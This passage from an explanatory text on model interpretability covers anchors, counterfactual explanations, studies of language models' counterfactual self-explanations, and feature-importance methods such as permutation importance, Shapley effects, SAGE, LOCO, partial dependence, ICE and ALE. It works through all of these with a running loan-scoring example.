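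Anchors can reveal odd behaviour that a list of scores would hide. One system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog said "dog" in reply to almost any question beginning with "What", including "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The anchor for one of these answers was the single word "What".

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They told 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to answer only when they were very confident. For a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, students answered 43% of the new cases after seeing one anchor and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. LIME therefore led to more correct answers in total, but also to wrong answers in over a quarter of all cases. After a second explanation,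 the students' answers were about equally accurate with both methods on this model, but clearly more accurate with anchors on another model that predicted re-arrest. The main benefit seems to be that people can tell when an anchor doesn't apply.

But an anchor rule often doesn't apply. In tests with simulated users, average coverage ranged from 29% down to about 1%, depending on the data and the model. Near a decision boundary, a rule may need so many conditions that it describes little more than the case itself. One example in *Anchors* has nine conditions. In a comparison on 100 test cases, *ReasonX* (2026) found that anchors covered fewer inputs as the required precision rose.

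The precision also depends on which altered inputs the program generates. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) criticises anchors for using artificial samples instead of the data's own distribution. But sampling from real data can also mislead. If nearly all of a bank's low-income applicants were self-employed and wanted long loans, "low income" would reach 95% precision on that data, and the bank might report it as the reason for refusals that have nothing to do with income.

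Changing the entries in an anchor doesn't guarantee a different decision, either. After taking a job and asking for a short loan, our applicant no longer fits the rule, but the bank still refuses. The anchor shows which entries keep the bank refusing, but the applicant needs a counterfactual to see which change is enough to reverse the decision.

### Adversarial examples and altered images

Security researchers use almost the same search to fool image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a model give the wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such change as a counterfactual under another name. However, an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, while a reader has to notice it for the explanation to be useful.

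Adversarial examples and counterfactuals also differ in plausibility. Adversarial methods typically make tiny changes to many pixels, and the result seems to lie slightly outside the space of real photographs. It still shows that the model's answer is fragile, but it doesn't show a doctor what the model looks for in an X-ray. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought that researchers needed a better description of what real images are like before counterfactuals could reliably explain image models.

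One way around this is to search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. The doctor could then see the same chest with less fluid around the lung, together with the model's new prediction. An altered image can also show something that a heat map doesn't. If a zebra loses its stripes but keeps its outline, and the label changes, the stripes mattered. But the generator might also alter the lighting or background, so the reader has to compare the pictures carefully. Even a change that looks natural to a person could contain a pattern that only the classifier responds to.

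### Edited text

When the input is text, a language model can write the altered version itself. Recent studies have asked language models to explain their own predictions in this way. The model classifies a text, edits it so that its answer should change, and then classifies the edited version. The edit is *valid* if the answer changes, and *minimal* if no smaller edit would have changed it.

In ordinary text, it is hard to check whether an edit is the smallest that changes the decision, because nobody can list every possible edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing simple tables in words. In one task, a model used a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. Only 1,600 houses were possible, so the researchers could get the model's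 answer for each one and find the true nearest counterfactual. The other two tasks concerned income and heart disease.

When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave valid ones, but the edits were far larger than needed. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an edit doesn't show where the model's decision changes. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

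When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%, while the share of exact answers rose only to 15%. An edit that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it misleads the user into thinking the change would have altered the decision. Rewording the request twenty ways didn't help the one model they tested this on. Inability to measure distance couldn't explain the failure either, since o3 correctly chose the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from another model and found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited case. Instructing it to make that prediction raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

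Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results for ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, tested on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may or may not follow from the other. On the film reviews, the edits made by the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, changed its own answer only 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% for the largest Qwen model. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gains in the later study came below that size.

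High flip rates don't show that the edits are minimal. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but did not measure whether a smaller edit would have worked. In the sample exchange they print, the model replaces every criticism in a negative review with praise, so readers can't tell which criticism decided the rating.

They also tried asking the model to list the important words before editing. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked. They say it made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, it lowered the flip rate in nine settings and raised it in eleven. The decline was clearest among Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, where the rate fell in all six settings. For those models, at least, the edits looked more sensible to people but were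 less accurate as explanations of the model.

Neither study covers the strongest models now in use, so the exact rates may be out of date. But anyone can check a proposed edit by running the model on it in a fresh conversation, and can shrink an oversized edit by undoing its changes one at a time. A language model's suggestion is a good starting point if somebody runs these checks before showing it to a user.

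### Can the applicant rely on it?

A correct counterfactual may still be the wrong one to show, because several changes can be equally small and whoever writes the explanation chooses among them. If the bank mentions only employment, our applicant may give up even though a shorter loan would have been enough. Showing all the smallest changes helps when there are two, but a model with many features may have hundreds. The bank could ask applicants which entries they can change and search only among those.

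Counterfactuals also describe the model as it is now, and the bank may retrain it before the applicant comes back. Suppose the bank refits its formula to newer loans and the 15 in the last term falls to 8. An applicant who followed the advice and asked for a short loan would now score 58, and the bank would refuse again. The smallest change is especially likely to stop working after retraining because it takes the score only just past the threshold. A program can look for changes that pass the threshold by a wider margin. With a high income as well as a short loan, the applicant would score 85 now and 78 after retraining, but this asks a lot more of the applicant. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a few months.

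The most serious objection is that a change to the input can alter the model's output without altering the real outcome the model predicts. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the risk of diabetes. In one explanation, a person's risk score would be 0.51 if their insulin level were 154.3. That reading would change the score, but this is no evidence that altering the person's insulin would change their risk of diabetes.

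Wachter and colleagues reply that their explanations describe only the model and make no causal claims. They add that an accurate causal model of variables such as age, weight and pregnancies is very hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals without one to look for errors in their data. This is a good reply when someone wants to contest a decision. If the bank had wrongly recorded an employed applicant as self-employed, the counterfactual would point to the mistake.

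The reply is much weaker when the explanation is meant as advice. A short loan would get our applicant approved, but it would also raise the monthly payments, which might make default more likely. The bank would have to check repayment records to find out, and even those might be misleading, because self-employed people who choose short loans may differ in other ways from those who choose long ones.

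## Summarising a model feature by feature

A counterfactual helps one applicant, but the bank's manager is more likely to ask which entries on the form matter most to the model, or how scores change as loans get longer. The usual answer is one number or curve per feature, computed over many applicants. Some of these statistics measure the model's error, which requires the true outcomes, while others measure only its output. For the loan model, we can treat its own scores as the true values, so its error starts at zero.

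### Shuffling a feature

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, where he tested each tree on the cases left out of its training sample. The procedure works for any model:

1. Measure the model's average error on cases with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the shuffled cases and measure the error again.
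4. Subtract the first error from the second.

If *L* is the loss, meaning the penalty for one prediction, the importance of feature *j* is

(1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* [*L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ* with *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*))]

On average, shuffling income gives half of the loan applicants the wrong income. Their scores are then off by 20 points, a squared error of 400, and everyone else's score is still right, so the expected squared error is 200. Shuffling loan length moves half of the scores by 30 points, so the expected squared error is half of 900, or 450. Shuffling employment also gives an expected squared error of 450.

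A single shuffle of eight applicants could give loan length any value from 0 to 900, depending on how many end up with a different loan. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a free software package for such measures, recommends repeating the shuffle to get a stable estimate.

The ranking depends on how the bank measures error. If it counts wrong decisions instead of squared points, shuffling income does not change accuracy, because income never changes a decision. Shuffling loan length reverses the decision for half of the applicants, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

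Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. They call the result *model reliance*:

reliance = expected loss with the feature's value taken from another case / expected loss without the switch

A reliance of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a reliance of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio is undefined for the loan model because its original error is zero. If real outcomes scattered around its scores with a mean squared error of 50, the ratio would be 5 for income and 10 for loan length. With an error of 500, the ratios would be only 1.4 and 1.9, although scrambling would still raise the error by 200 and 450. Comparing ratios between datasets that differ in predictability is therefore risky.

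Measures of error can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose the repayment records show that the right score is 50 + 20*a*, which doesn't depend on loan length or employment. The loan model is then off by 15 points for every applicant. Shuffling loan length doesn't change the size of that error, so loan length gets an importance of zero, even though changing it moves any applicant's score by 30 points.

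If the right score is 50 + 20*a* − 15*te*, the model has the sign of the interaction wrong and every score is off by 30 points. Shuffling loan length corrects half of the scores by chance, so the importance is −450 and the reliance is one half. Fisher and colleagues point out that a reliance below 1 can arise when a model gets the direction of a relationship wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race shouldn't rely on a measure of error alone, because a low value could mean that the model ignores race or that it uses race badly.

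Permutation importance also describes only the particular model that someone fitted. In the earlier case, everyone with a low income lives in the north and everyone with a high income lives in the south. If *r* is 1 for the south and 0 for the north, the formulas 50 + 20*a* + 15*te*, 50 + 20*r* + 15*te* and 50 + 40*a* − 20*r* + 15*te* all give the same score for any given real applicant. Shuffling income raises the error by 200 with the first formula, 0 with the second and 800 with the third.

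Fisher and colleagues call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a *Rashomon set*, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe one event differently. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on each feature among these models. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, whose formula they couldn't see. They fitted their own models to its scores and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds only if at least one well-fitting model in their set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which an outsider can't check.

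### Shares of the variance

*Sobol indices* divide up the variance of the model's output, so they don't need true outcomes. They come from the study of computer simulations, where the person running the model can usually set each input independently. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the two most common versions:

main effect of *j* = Var(E[*f*(*X*) | *Xⱼ*])

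total effect of *j* = E[Var(*f*(*X*) | all features except *Xⱼ*)]

The main effect of feature *j* is the variance in the model's output that remains after averaging over all the other features. Its total effect is the variance that *j* causes when all the other features are fixed.

The scores of the eight loan applicants have a variance of 325. Income alone accounts for 100 of it, or 31%. Loan length alone accounts for none, because long and short loans both average 60 points, and employment alone accounts for none for the same reason. Together, loan length and employment account for the other 225, or 69%, all of which comes from their interaction because neither contributes alone.

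The total effects are 100 for income and 225 each for loan length and employment. They add up to 550 rather than 325 because the interaction between loan length and employment counts towards both. Income has the largest main effect but the smallest total effect.

Each total effect is also exactly half of the permutation importance. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that this holds for any model that predicts perfectly, if the loss is squared error and the features are independent. The factor of two arises because a shuffled value adds more error than a missing one. Without loan length, the best prediction is halfway between the scores for long and short loans. This is 15 points off for everyone, so the mean squared error is 225. With a shuffled loan length, half of the predictions are 30 points off, so the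 mean squared error is 450.

*Shapley effects* split the variance from an interaction equally among the features involved. In the loan model, income gets 31%, and loan length and employment get about 35% each. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) shows that with independent features, a feature's Shapley effect is never more than the average of its main and total effects. It also gives a quick test for interactions beyond pairs, which are absent if all the main and total shares add up to 200%. The loan model has no such interactions, because its main shares add up to 31% and its total shares to 169%.

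### Dividing up the accuracy

SAGE applies Shapley values to the model's error. Its inventors describe it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). The value of a set of features *S* is

*v*(*S*) = −E[*L*(*y*, *f_S*(*x*))] + constant

where *f_S* is the average output when real values from other cases replace the features outside *S*. With no features, the loan model predicts 60 for everyone and has an error of 325. Knowing income reduces the error by 100, whatever else is known. Knowing loan length reduces it by 225 if employment is already known and by nothing otherwise, so loan length gets the average, 112.5. Employment gets the same, and the three values add up to 325.

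These figures match the Shapley effects only because the model's scores are treated as correct. If the right score is 50 + 20*a*, as in the example where permutation importance was zero, income's value is still 100, but the values for loan length and employment are each −112.5 because using them makes the predictions worse. SAGE therefore reveals a fault that shuffling one feature at a time would miss. The 2020 paper reports that SAGE also helped to find corrupted features when a model performed unexpectedly badly.

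The usual alternative to Shapley values is to leave one feature out, refit the model and measure how much the error grows, a method known as LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and offer little beyond it. In an earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they point out that a Shapley value is LOCO averaged over every smaller model, and question why models that nobody would use should count.

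LOCO is the natural choice for a bank deciding whether to drop a question from its form, because it measures the effect of removing a feature, which a SAGE value doesn't. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen found counterexamples in which Shapley values are a poor guide to which features to keep. SAGE is more useful when the values have to add up to the model's overall performance.

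| Statistic | What it measures | Income | Loan length | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | Error | 200 | 450 | 450 |
| Permutation importance, accuracy of decisions | Error | 0 | 50 points | 50 points |
| LOCO, squared error | Error | 100 | 225 | 225 |
| SAGE, squared error | Error | 100 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Main effect, share of variance | Output | 31% | 0% | 0% |
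| Total effect, share of variance | Output | 31% | 69% | 69% |

### Average curves and individual curves

None of these numbers shows whether a longer loan raises or lowers the score. A *partial dependence* plot is meant to show this. To find its height at a value *v*, a program gives every applicant that value, leaves their other entries alone and averages the scores:

PD*ⱼ*(*v*) = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* *f*(*xᵢ* with feature *j* set to *v*)

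The plot rises from 50 to 70 for income but is flat at 60 for loan length, which seems to contradict the ranking that put loan length above income.

*Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves resolve the contradiction by plotting a separate line for each applicant instead of an average. Each line shows how that applicant's score would change with the feature. From a short loan to a long one, the line rises by 30 points for employed applicants and falls by 30 for the self-employed, so the changes cancel when the partial dependence plot averages them. Our refused applicant's line falls from 65 to 35.

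*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE curves and two variants. The centred version starts every line at the same height. For loan length, that removes the differences due to income and leaves two lines, one rising and one falling. The derivative version plots the slope of each line, which makes it easier to see where the lines diverge. Like partial dependence, all these plots are computed from the model's output, without true outcomes.

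The individual lines also help answer questions about decisions. Both partial dependence plots are flat because the average approval rate is 50% at both income levels and both loan lengths. But while every individual line for income is also flat, the lines for loan length cross.

*VINE* (2019) points out that with thousands of applicants, the lines overlap so much that interesting ones disappear. Friedman's *H-statistic* is a single number that can show when averaging has obscured differences between applicants. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the variance in two features' joint partial dependence that their separate plots don't explain. For loan length and employment, the joint partial dependence is 60 + 15*te* and both separate plots are flat, so the statistic is 100%. For income and loan length, it is zero.

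### Features that depend on each other

So far, all eight combinations have been equally common. Suppose instead that employed people only ask for long loans and self-employed people only for short ones, so that *t* always equals *e*. Our refused applicant could not then exist. Every real applicant would score 65 or 85, and the average would be 75.

The partial dependence plot for loan length still shows a score of 60 at both ends, which is lower than any real score. Half of the cases it averages are people who never apply, such as self-employed people with long loans. Shuffling loan length also still raises the model's error by 450, and all of that increase comes from such people.

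*Conditional* permutation importance avoids these combinations by shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. All employed applicants now have long loans, so shuffling loan length among them changes nothing. Shuffling it among the self-employed changes nothing either, so the conditional importance of loan length is zero.

The same choice arose over how to replace a missing value in a single input. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes ordinary shuffling and partial dependence as "true to the model" and conditional methods as "true to the data". The loan formula does use loan length, but someone who already knows an applicant's employment learns nothing more from loan length. The *xplainfi* package also offers an intermediate version, *relative feature importance*, in which the user chooses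 which other features the replacement values must match.

Dependence between inputs also complicates variance shares. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), Sobol indices can't be read as percentages of explained variance when the inputs are dependent. Shapley effects still can, but they may assign a share of the variance to an input that has no effect on the output.

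### Experiments on shuffling

The loan formula still works for an impossible applicant, because we know what it does for every input. A trained model has no training data for such applicants, so its predictions for them are extrapolations. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling and partial dependence therefore depend heavily on extrapolation.

They tested this on invented data whose true formula they knew:

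*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + 0*x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇ + 0.8*x*₈ + 1.2*x*₉ + 1.5*x*₁₀ + a little noise

All ten features ranged from 0 to 1, so the first five, which have equal coefficients, should tie in importance. With 2,000 cases and independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for random forests, small neural networks and linear models. Hooker and Mentch then gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and the networks, those two now ranked above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger coefficient. For the linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

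The error faded with more data when the correlation was weak, but a strong correlation still caused some distortion at 5,000 cases. The linear models weren't affected because a straight line continues in the same direction outside the data. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

In a smaller experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases where *y* depended only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ was strongly correlated with *x*₁. The real cases lay along a diagonal, from both features low to both high. Shuffling *x*₂ produced cases with a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂. Each tree predicts by averaging nearby training cases, and the cases nearest to these new ones could come from either end of the diagonal. The predictions therefore often changed a lot, which made the irrelevant *x*₂ look important. Neural networks failed differently, because networks trained on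 different samples made widely different predictions for cases outside the data.

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling, LOCO, or shuffling a feature and refitting the model. In their tests, these methods ranked the features in much the same order. In their data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but was quite unimportant when they shuffled it and refitted the random forest. Someone choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

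All of these remedies lower the importance of *x*₁ and *x*₂ when the two are correlated. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this and call it the compensation effect, because each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. They suggest removing both features together where this matters. In a later version of the paper, written with Zhou, they still prefer conditional methods.

Zhu and Apley agree that extrapolation is a fault but consider underestimation just as serious. Take the model *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ with *x*₂ always equal to *x*₁. Conditional shuffling gives both features zero importance, although no other feature affects the output. More generally, in a linear model where two features with variance 1 have correlation *ρ*, the total effect of the first is *β*₁²(1 − *ρ*²), where *β*₁ is its coefficient. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of its importance. A third, independent feature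 with a much smaller coefficient could then rank above both.

Zhu and Apley also question whether importances should add up to the variance. Suppose two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their effects nearly cancel, so the output hardly varies. Importances that add up to the variance would then both be close to zero, even though changing either feature alone would change the output. This matters if someone later controls the two features separately.

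Borgonovo and colleagues favour conditional methods but criticise how they are usually implemented. Some methods shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict, which can still create points outside the data. Borgonovo and colleagues propose transforming each feature to a normal distribution before shuffling and reversing the transformation afterwards. They repeated the ten-feature experiment and compared the results with what they took to be the true importance values. For *x*₁, this value was 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, down from 0.167 with independent features. The two versions of their method gave results close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks, but the results varied more for random forests.

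Ordinary shuffling did better in this replication than Hooker and Mentch had found. It exaggerated the importance of *x*₁ and *x*₂ only for the forests, while the scores for the neural networks stayed close to those in the independent case. The amount of exaggeration evidently depends on how well the model extrapolates.

The "true values" in this test also depend on the conditional definition. The linear models gave *x*₁ about the same importance at both correlations, which Borgonovo and colleagues count as wrong, though Zhu and Apley would accept it because the coefficient hadn't changed.

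Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to a dataset of Boston house prices. Ordinary shuffling gave the feature that records land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Their first conditional method reduced this importance to 0.72 and their second to 54. Both reductions suggest that extrapolation inflated the original figure, but the gap between them shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of conditional method. The random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

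### Accumulated local effects

Curves need a separate remedy. Averaging only over real cases that have the value in question mixes up the effects of different features. For *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ with *x*₂ = *x*₁, the average output at a given *x*₁ is 2*x*₁. The curve therefore has a slope of 2, although the coefficient of *x*₁ in the formula is 1. The other half of the slope comes from *x*₂, which rises with *x*₁.

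Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects*, or ALE, to separate the two. The procedure adds up small changes:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, each with about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper edge and then at the lower edge, and subtract.
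3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

If *z*₀, *z*₁, … are the edges of the intervals and *nₖ* is the number of cases in interval *k*, the height at *v* before the shift is

ALE*ⱼ*(*v*) = Σ*ₖ* (1/*nₖ*) × Σ*ᵢ* [*f*(*zₖ*, other features of *i*) − *f*(*zₖ₋₁*, other features of *i*)]

where *k* runs up to the interval that contains *v*, and *i* runs over the cases in interval *k*. In the example with *x*₂ = *x*₁, both runs for a case use the same *x*₂, so it drops out of the subtraction. Each difference is just the width of the interval, and the curve has a slope of 1. Partial dependence also gives a slope of 1 if the model is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂, but it gets there through cases far from the data, where a trained model could do anything.

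Apley demonstrated this with 200 cases in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ were nearly equal and the true formula was *x*₁ + *x*₂². He fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves came close to the correct straight line and parabola. The partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of *x*₁, because the tree had overestimated the output in a corner of the input space with no data. He then trained neural networks on 50 new datasets with added noise. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were of little use.

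ALE also takes less computing because it runs the model only twice per case, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence at 50 points needs 50 runs per case.

But ALE relies on small changes in a feature's value, which aren't possible when the feature has only two values. When *t* always equals *e*, switching any applicant from a short loan to a long one produces a combination of values that no real applicant has, so ALE can't correct the loan length curve.

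ALE can't summarise a strong interaction in one curve, either. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where the features have a standard normal distribution and correlation *ρ*, the partial dependence on *x*₁ is flat. The ALE curve is the parabola *ρ*(*x*₁² − 1), because *x*₂ tends to be positive when *x*₁ is, so raising *x*₁ then raises the output. Apley doesn't claim that either curve is better, and advises looking at the effect of the two features together.

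Zhu and Apley later turned ALE into a measure of feature importance. They add up the small changes along many separate paths through the data and take the variance of the resulting curves. Because they don't average the changes first, interactions don't cancel out. In their examples, the ranking agreed with ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and was more reliable when it didn't.

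Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other measures based on ALE in the ten-feature experiment. One was far from their true values. The other gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same importance as *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅ despite the correlation, which is what Zhu and Apley think a measure should do. The two groups are partly measuring different things, so further simulations won't settle which is right. A bank should use a conditional measure or LOCO to find out what it would lose by dropping a question, but an ALE-based measure is a better fit for finding out how strongly its model reacts to each answer.

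### Confidence intervals

An importance computed from a sample of cases is an estimate. A simple confidence interval for it can be calculated from how much the increase in loss varies from case to case. When the bank shuffles loan length with all eight combinations equally common, the loss grows by either 0 or 900 per applicant, with a mean and standard deviation of 450. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error is 4.5, so a 95% interval runs from about 441 to 459.

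This method fails for features with no importance, which are often the ones people most want to test. If *t* always equals *e*, conditional shuffling of loan length never changes the loss, so the spread is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that the standard formula is valid only when the importance isn't zero. One remedy is to widen the interval by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The paper also proposes a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes in loss by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. The test takes into account that the program has to estimate which replacement values are realistic.

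*Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) repeats the observation, from the later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, that conditional shuffling, LOCO and other refitting methods estimate the same underlying quantity. Analysts therefore have some freedom to choose the method that is easiest to run, as long as they account for the factor of two.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that estimates from ordinary shuffling are sound only if the shuffled cases still fall where real data could occur. Conditional sampling meets this condition automatically. More data doesn't help if the condition fails. When *t* equals *e*, ordinary shuffling with 10,000 applicants would still give an interval of about 441 to 459, but it would describe a result that no real applicant could produce.

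### Curves for subgroups

ICE curves show that an average is misleading, but they don't identify which applicants differ. Recent methods group applicants whose curves have the same shape and draw one average curve for each group. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* cites 2024 work by Herbinger and others that divides the data this way.

To find the groups, a program needs a measure of how much the lines differ. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the variance of the individual effects at each value of the feature, averaged over all the values. If we shift each loan length line so that its mean is zero, the lines for employed applicants run from −15 to +15, and those for self-employed applicants run from +15 to −15. The variance is 225 at both ends.

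Splitting the applicants by income leaves a spread of 225 among the loan-length curves in each half. Splitting them by employment reduces the spread to zero, so the program splits by employment and draws two curves, one rising from 45 to 75 and the other falling from 75 to 45. A surrogate tree grown on the same scores would have split on income first. The subgroup method does better because it splits on differences in the effect of loan length rather than differences in the average score.

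With more features, removing every interaction could take many splits and leave some groups too small to describe reliably. *GRANITE* (2026) lets the user keep interactions between pairs of features and split only to remove those among three or more. In one test with 2,000 cases, a single split on *x*₃ was enough, and the model became −*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₁*x*₄ in one group and *x*₁ + 0.7*x*₁*x*₂ in the other. A reader can follow either formula, though each still needs a plot of two features together.

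Dependent features can mislead these methods as well. When *t* always equals *e*, the lines for loan length still disagree by the same amount, but real applicants exist at only one end of each line. *Interpretability-by-Design* defends using partial dependence to find groups, arguing that a real interaction will show up even if the curves are biased. But a model that behaves erratically outside its data could still produce false alarms. For ICE plots, Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing a line solid only where the feature's value is realistic for that case. On the loan plot, the solid part of each line would shrink to a single point, and the bank could see that it has no evidence about what a different loan length would do.

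## Turning many single-input explanations into statistics

A partial dependence plot averages curves that each describe one applicant, and a program can average attributions the same way. Søgaard argues this works for every local method, as long as the cases come independently from the same source. The bank could compute SHAP values for ten thousand applicants and average them, without shuffling anything.

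Søgaard argues that local methods can't be unfaithful because they only read off quantities and don't fit anything that could be inaccurate, though he adds that people can still misinterpret the quantities. Even if he is right, averaging doesn't make misinterpretation less likely. An average of ten thousand gradients has the same weaknesses as one gradient, and it describes the model only on the cases averaged.

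### What the average inherits

The loan model shows how much the aggregate statistics depend on the local method. The table gives each feature's mean absolute attribution over all eight applicants.

| Local method | Income | Loan length | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| SHAP | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Income ranks first with gradients and SHAP, and last with gradient times input and occlusion. The latter two methods count the interaction twice for every applicant, so their averages do too. The average gradient still depends on how the lender coded the features.

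The ranking also depends on the sample. Suppose that nine in ten applicants have a high income, that the other two features stay evenly spread, and that the bank takes its SHAP baseline from this new sample. Because a high income is now common, it gets only +2, while a low income gets −18. The mean size for income falls from 10 to 3.6, below the 7.5 for each of the other features, so income drops from first place to last even though the formula is the same.

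### Means with and without signs

The simplest summary is the signed mean. SHAP gives income +10 for high-income applicants and −10 for the others. Loan length and employment each get +7.5 for the four approved applicants and −7.5 for the four refused ones. All three means are therefore zero.

This would happen with any model if the features were independent and the baseline came from the same sample, because SHAP values measure departures from an average, which cancel out. A signed mean is more useful when the sample is a subset of the baseline. With all eight applicants as the baseline, the means over the four refused applicants are 0 for income and −7.5 each for loan length and employment. They add up to −15, the gap between the refused applicants' average score of 45 and the overall average of 60. The mean for income is 0 because half of the refused applicants have a high income.

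The more common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is 10 for income and 7.5 each for loan length and employment. A bar chart of these values puts income first, but shuffling put it last, with an error of 200 against 450 for each of the others. The rankings differ because SHAP splits the 15-point interaction of loan length and employment equally between them, whereas shuffling either one disrupts the whole interaction, so the full resulting error counts toward each. Both rankings are correct, because the SHAP chart shows how far each feature's share typically moves a score from the average, while shuffling shows how much worse the predictions get when the model has the wrong value for a feature.

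Income ranks first in the SHAP chart only because loan length and employment share a larger effect. If the bank treated those two as a single feature, its mean absolute value would be 15, ahead of income's 10.

Local explanations can also produce the same ranking as shuffling. Squaring the occlusion values before averaging them gives 100, 225 and 225, which are the total effects and half the permutation importances. The two rankings therefore disagree because they count the interaction differently, not because one started from single cases.

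Even two statistics named after Shapley can disagree. Shapley effects square the interaction and then divide it, so loan length gets half of 225, or 112.5. SHAP values have already divided the interaction, so squaring them gives loan length 7.5², or 56.25. The label "Shapley importance" on a chart could refer to either statistic.

The SHAP values also depend on which output is being explained. If the bank computes them for the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, income gets zero for every applicant, and the mean absolute values become 0, 0.25 and 0.25. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* argues that "which explanation method is best?" is an ill-posed question, because each method gives one perspective and is easy to misread alone. The bank's manager would do better with two charts, each labelled with the question it answers.

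### Getting the direction back

Mean absolute values don't show whether a long loan raises or lowers the score. The bank can recover the direction by splitting the applicants by employment and comparing long loans with short ones within each group. Among the employed, loan length gets +7.5 for a long loan and −7.5 for a short one, and among the self-employed the signs are reversed. Averaging over both loan lengths would still give zero in each group, because each has as many long loans as short ones. With gradients, averaging within each group is enough. The average gradient for loan length is +15 among the employed and −15 among the self-employed, but zero overall.

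The bank could also give each group its own baseline. Everyone in a group has the same employment, so employment then gets zero and loan length gets the full 15 points. The mean absolute values become 15 for loan length, 10 for income and 0 for employment, so loan length now ranks first.

If nobody knows in advance which feature to split on, it can help to plot every point, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each applicant. The dot's position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value. In the income row, all the low-income dots are at −10 and all the high-income dots are at +10. In the loan-length row, both colours appear at both ends, which suggests an interaction. Colouring the same dots by employment doesn't separate them either. To separate them, a reader needs a scatter plot with loan length on one axis, its attribution on the other, and employment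 as the colour.

### Picking a few cases

A person may prefer a handful of complete explanations to a summary of thousands. Søgaard refers readers to the original LIME paper for a way to get from single cases to the whole model. Its method, *submodular pick*, chooses a few cases that between them show the important features:

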